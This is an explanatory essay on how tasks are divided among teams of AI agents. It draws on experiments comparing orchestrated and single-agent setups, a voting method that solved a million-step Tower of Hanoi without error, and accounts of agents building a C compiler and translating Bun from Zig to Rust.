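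With AI agents, researchers can run an experiment that is very hard to do with people. They can give the same model the same task, divided in several ways, and no run has any memory of the others. The open-source projects and firms that MacCormack and colleagues compared, by contrast, had different programmers as well as different ways of working.

### One task, five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

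- one agent working alone
- independent agents, whose results a final step joins together without checking them
- an orchestrator, which divides the task among other agents and checks what they send back
- agents that debate with each other until they agree
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some discussion between the agents

Anthropic withdrew one of the models partway through, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget, so a team could not score higher just by using more computation. The table shows the average success rates on the two task sets with the most striking results.

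| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Crafting in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent agents | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Orchestrator | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Debate | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% |

The financial tasks resemble a junior analyst's work. For a question about a merger, the orchestrator had one agent follow the news and the regulators, another read the companies' filings, and a third assess the effect on operations. A single agent did these things in turn, and its analysis was too narrow.

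The orchestrator raised the success rate by 28 percentage points over a single agent, a relative increase of 81%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the task's natural division into parts such as revenue, costs and market conditions. But that can only be part of the explanation, because teams with no orchestrator to divide the work also did much better than a single agent. Even independent agents gained about 20 percentage points.

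In the crafting tasks, an agent has to make objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. An orchestrator assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe takes one quick lookup and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Messages between the agents used up the team's budget.

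Effects on the other task sets were smaller. The best teams gained 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks. On command-line tasks, independent agents gained 1.7% and orchestrated ones lost 19.2%. On fixing software bugs, every team did worse than a single agent, by 2% to 15%. Across all six sets, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

Kim and colleagues then tried to predict the best of the five arrangements from measurable facts, such as a general score for the model's ability, the number of tools a task involves, and how often a single agent succeeds at it. Their formula was right for 87% of the combinations they had held back, compared with 54% for a formula that used only the model's ability and 20% for random guessing.

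This result is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. The held-out combinations came from the same six task sets as the rest, so a researcher who remembered which arrangement usually worked best on each set might also have done well. The formula had trouble predicting success rates on a task set that was not used to fit it. Anyone using the formula must also first run a single agent on the task.

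The formula also contains no measure of how well a task separates into parts, although Kim and colleagues think this matters most. Their complexity score, which runs from 0 to 1, is almost the same for the financial tasks (0.407) and the crafting tasks (0.419). They explained the difference between the two kinds of task by examining what the agents had done.

Their most reliable finding is that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, this rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. It supports the solver-relative view, because the best arrangement for a task can change from a team to a single agent as models improve. It may also explain part of the contrast in the table, since single agents were above the threshold in crafting and below it in finance. It can't explain all of it, because single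 agents did nearly as well at fixing bugs (52.2%) as at crafting, yet the worst team lost only 15% there, compared with 70% in crafting.

The best size for a team depended on the model too. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, success peaked at seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the least text per agent in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as teams grew. For example, if four agents use 100 units each and eight use 80 each, the total rises from 400 to 640.

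### A million moves without a mistake

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in crafting to the tasks being sequential, meaning each step depends on the one before. But Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues succeeded at an entirely sequential task by dividing it into the smallest possible steps (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

The task was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves to solve. Language models that try to write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six discs and almost never with more.

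Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, roughly the accuracy of the models in this experiment. The chance that it gets all 1,048,575 moves right is 0.999¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵, or less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. To have a fifty-fifty chance, it would have to average no more than one mistake in about 1.5 million moves.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent. To correct mistakes, they kept asking new agents for the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. Suppose each agent is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, and there is only one possible wrong answer. Reversing every vote in a series that the right answer wins gives a series that the wrong answer wins. The winner has k more votes than the loser in both, so the first series is (p/q)ᵏ times as likely as the second. This is true of every such pair, so the odds that the right answer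 wins are (p/q)ᵏ to 1.

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the odds are 999³ to 1, or nearly a billion to one. The chance of getting all the moves right is then

[1 + (q/p)ᵏ]⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵

which gives these figures:

| Lead required (k) | One mistake per 1,000 answers | One mistake per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

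Raising the required lead by one vote adds only about one more answer per move. At one mistake per 1,000 answers, tripling the work is therefore enough to turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. In the real experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, with a required lead of three, and every move was correct.

The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently. If the model usually preferred the wrong answer on even one move, more voting would make failure more certain. The researchers discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again, because they found that such answers were a sign of confusion. About one in ten answers was wrong once the length passed roughly 700 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even with this filtering, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

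Larger pieces make voting harder, because two agents agree only if all their moves match. At 99.9% accuracy per move, an agent would get a piece of 10,000 moves right only about once in 22,000 attempts. But pieces somewhat longer than a single move can cost less. With pieces of 25 moves, the job needs 41,943 correct votes instead of more than a million. By the researchers' formula, a lead of two votes is then enough for a 95% chance of success, and the whole job costs about a third less than with single moves. The formula assumes that agents are as reliable in the middle of a long answer as on a single move, which Meyerson and colleagues doubt. Still, the best size for a piece depends on how often the solver makes mistakes.

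Most of this success depends on knowing the steps in advance. In one standard strategy for the puzzle, the smallest disc moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the turns in between, only one legal move doesn't involve that disc. So an agent only needs to know where the discs are and which one moved last, no matter how many moves came before. The researchers gave each agent this information and told it what strategy to follow. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than devise one, and they describe finding the best division automatically as an open question.

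The experiment also shows that having a sequential task was only part of the crafting teams' trouble. Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle between moves, where little information has to pass. The orchestrator divided a three-step job into roles, so the agents had to tell each other things that a single agent would have known. The crafting teams also had a fixed budget, while Meyerson and colleagues could add votes. Dividing a sequential task can't save time through parallel work, but it can make mistakes easier to catch.

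### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In most large projects, nobody can list the steps beforehand. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Claude's maker, Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. He describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, dates to 5 February 2026. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

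With no orchestrator, each agent picked what seemed the next most obvious problem and claimed it by putting a small file in a shared folder. At first this worked well, because the compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests and each agent could work on a different failing one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

The tests divided the work but not the compiler's code, so agents working on different tests often changed the same code and had to merge conflicting edits. The tests were useful because each agent could check for itself whether it had succeeded.

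The Linux kernel had no such checks. It consists of thousands of files, but the agents could see only whether the whole thing worked. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler known to build the kernel correctly. He wrote a program that randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, an agent could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

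Like Simon's safe without the clicks, the kernel had separate parts, but the agents couldn't take advantage of that until they could test its files separately. If the new compiler gets one of 1,000 files wrong, an agent can find that file in about ten attempts by switching half of the remaining suspects to GCC each time.

The method works because compilers for the same kind of processor follow shared conventions for how one compiled file calls another, so files from two compilers can run together. Carlini found this narrow interface, but earlier engineers had created it by agreeing on those conventions, and the kernel's developers had already divided the kernel into files.

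Even so, the files weren't completely independent. Some pairs worked when the new compiler compiled either file alone but failed when it compiled both. If an agent splits the suspect files in half and the two files in such a pair end up in different halves, both halves pass. A set of 1,000 files has 499,500 pairs, too many for agents to test easily. Finding the failing pairs required *delta debugging*, which systematically narrows down the combination that causes a failure.

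Other problems were hard to divide at all. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. The code the compiler produced for one early stage of starting an x86 computer exceeded 60 kilobytes, but Linux allows only 32. The agents never solved this, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage. A limit on total size is hard to split among agents because every piece of code counts towards it.

The agents also kept rewriting functions that already existed, perhaps because each session began with no memory of the program. Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Chris Lattner, who has designed several widely used compilers, later reviewed the code. One of the points in his review that struck Willison was that design becomes more important as AI systems take over writing code.

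### Files that were already there

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using a program's existing files to divide the work of translating it. Bun, which runs JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig, spread over 1,448 files. Sumner wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He had agents translate the files one at a time, keeping as close to the original as possible. An agent didn't need to know how the other files worked inside, because their functions would still do the same things.

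The translators did need to agree on some decisions, and a guide and a table served as their design rules. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing the guide, which showed how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then went through every field in the program's data structures, worked out how long the program would need that piece of memory, and recorded the answers in the table. These answers can depend on code in many files, so translators who guessed separately might have produced files that didn't fit together.

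The agents still interfered with each other through their tools. About two minutes into the full translation, they began setting aside and discarding each other's unfinished changes. A dependency matrix of Bun would not have shown this coupling, because it came from the agents' shared workspace. Sumner banned the commands responsible and spread 64 agents over four copies of the code.

Keeping the old files also left open how to group them. Rust compiles code in units called crates, and Sumner wanted about 100 of them so that Bun would compile faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, but parts of Bun did. This had done no harm in Zig, where the whole program was effectively one unit. Sumner had tried to regroup the code just before the translation, but that wasn't enough, so he had agents decide where the code in the circles should go and then move it. This exposed about 16,000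 compiler errors, which the 64 agents fixed crate by crate.

Sumner next divided the work by command, with each agent fixing the crashes in one of Bun's commands, and finally by test file. The project used four divisions in eleven days. Each suited what the agents could check at that stage, from whether a translated file matched its original to whether Bun passed its tests. Once the full test suite was running on Bun's automated testing system, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

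Each project is a single case, and both men work for Anthropic, which also owns Bun, so their accounts aren't neutral evidence of how capable the agents are. The accounts are better evidence of where divisions fail, because neither man had an obvious reason to invent the overwritten fixes or the discarded changes.

### Agents that choose their own division

Some systems leave the division to the model. A *recursive language model* can call copies of itself to work on parts of a problem. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a version that Zhang and colleagues developed in 2025 for very long documents. The model explores the document with a program, reads fragments, gives subquestions to copies of itself, and adds their answers to a running result. On a test called OOLONG, it still did well with a million tokens, while models that read everything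 at once did much worse.

How well this works should depend on the question as well as the document. Suppose a company has 10,000 letters from customers and wants to know how many complain about late deliveries. A model can give 100 letters to each of 100 copies of itself and add up their counts. If the company instead wants to know whether any two letters contradict each other, the same division leaves about 99% of the pairs unchecked, because each copy can compare only the letters in its own batch.

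The result on OOLONG shows that dividing a long document can help, but not that the model divides it better than a person would. A programmer could have told the model to read the letters in batches of 100 and add up the results.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a different design, credited to Yang and colleagues (2026). When the model reaches a subproblem, it opens a new *frame*, a separate stretch of text, and can read only that text until it finishes. Only the answer then goes back to the frame above. As in HCH, this keeps each piece small, but anything else the model found along the way is lost.

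Frames suit the way programming textbooks divide the Tower of Hanoi. To move 20 discs, the model would open a frame for moving the top 19 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and open another frame for moving the 19 onto it. Each of those frames would divide its task the same way, with at most 20 frames open at once. Meyerson and colleagues' agents made the same moves as a chain of single steps, so even this simple puzzle has two good decompositions. Every move in the chain is easy to vote on, whereas the nested frames make it easy to see what each group of moves is for.

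Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct a swarm of agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares it with other models in that role. Its measures include the average number of agents running at once and how many times longer the work would have taken if they had run one after another. Kimi K2.5 had the most agents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

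Suppose an orchestrator spends 20 minutes planning and combining results, and four agents each work for 10 minutes at the same time. The job takes 30 minutes instead of 60, so four agents make it only twice as fast. If two of them run the same search, they look just as busy but contribute less. *SwarmBench* concludes that orchestrators need to avoid waiting and repeated work. A model rewarded in training for keeping many agents busy may learn to divide tasks that one agent should do alone.

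These two measures also can't show whether different models divide a task in the same places, since two orchestrators could save equal amounts of time with different plans. To find out, researchers could repeat Paulo and Belrose's test with orchestrators instead of sparse autoencoders, comparing how orchestrators from different training runs divide the same tasks. If the divisions differed a lot but worked equally well, that would count against uniqueness.

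Agreement would be harder to interpret. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of plans and job descriptions, so models from different companies might agree because they learned the same human habits. This may have happened with the crafting teams, whose roles of researcher, stock checker and maker would be sensible in a workshop but weren't needed to make the wall. A better test would use problems with no customary division, such as the random networks of Correa and colleagues, where researchers can calculate the best subgoals and change how much the model can remember.

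The evidence on whether agents divide work better than people do is also indirect. Carlini, not his agents, thought of using GCC to test the kernel in parts. In Sumner's project, though, agents resolved the circular dependencies that his own regrouping had left. If the bitter lesson holds here, learned divisions will eventually outperform those that people design. A fair comparison would have a person and a model each divide the same tasks, then give both plans to the same agents with the same budget. It should also include a single agent with no plan, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment a single agent beat every kind of team on two of the six task sets.
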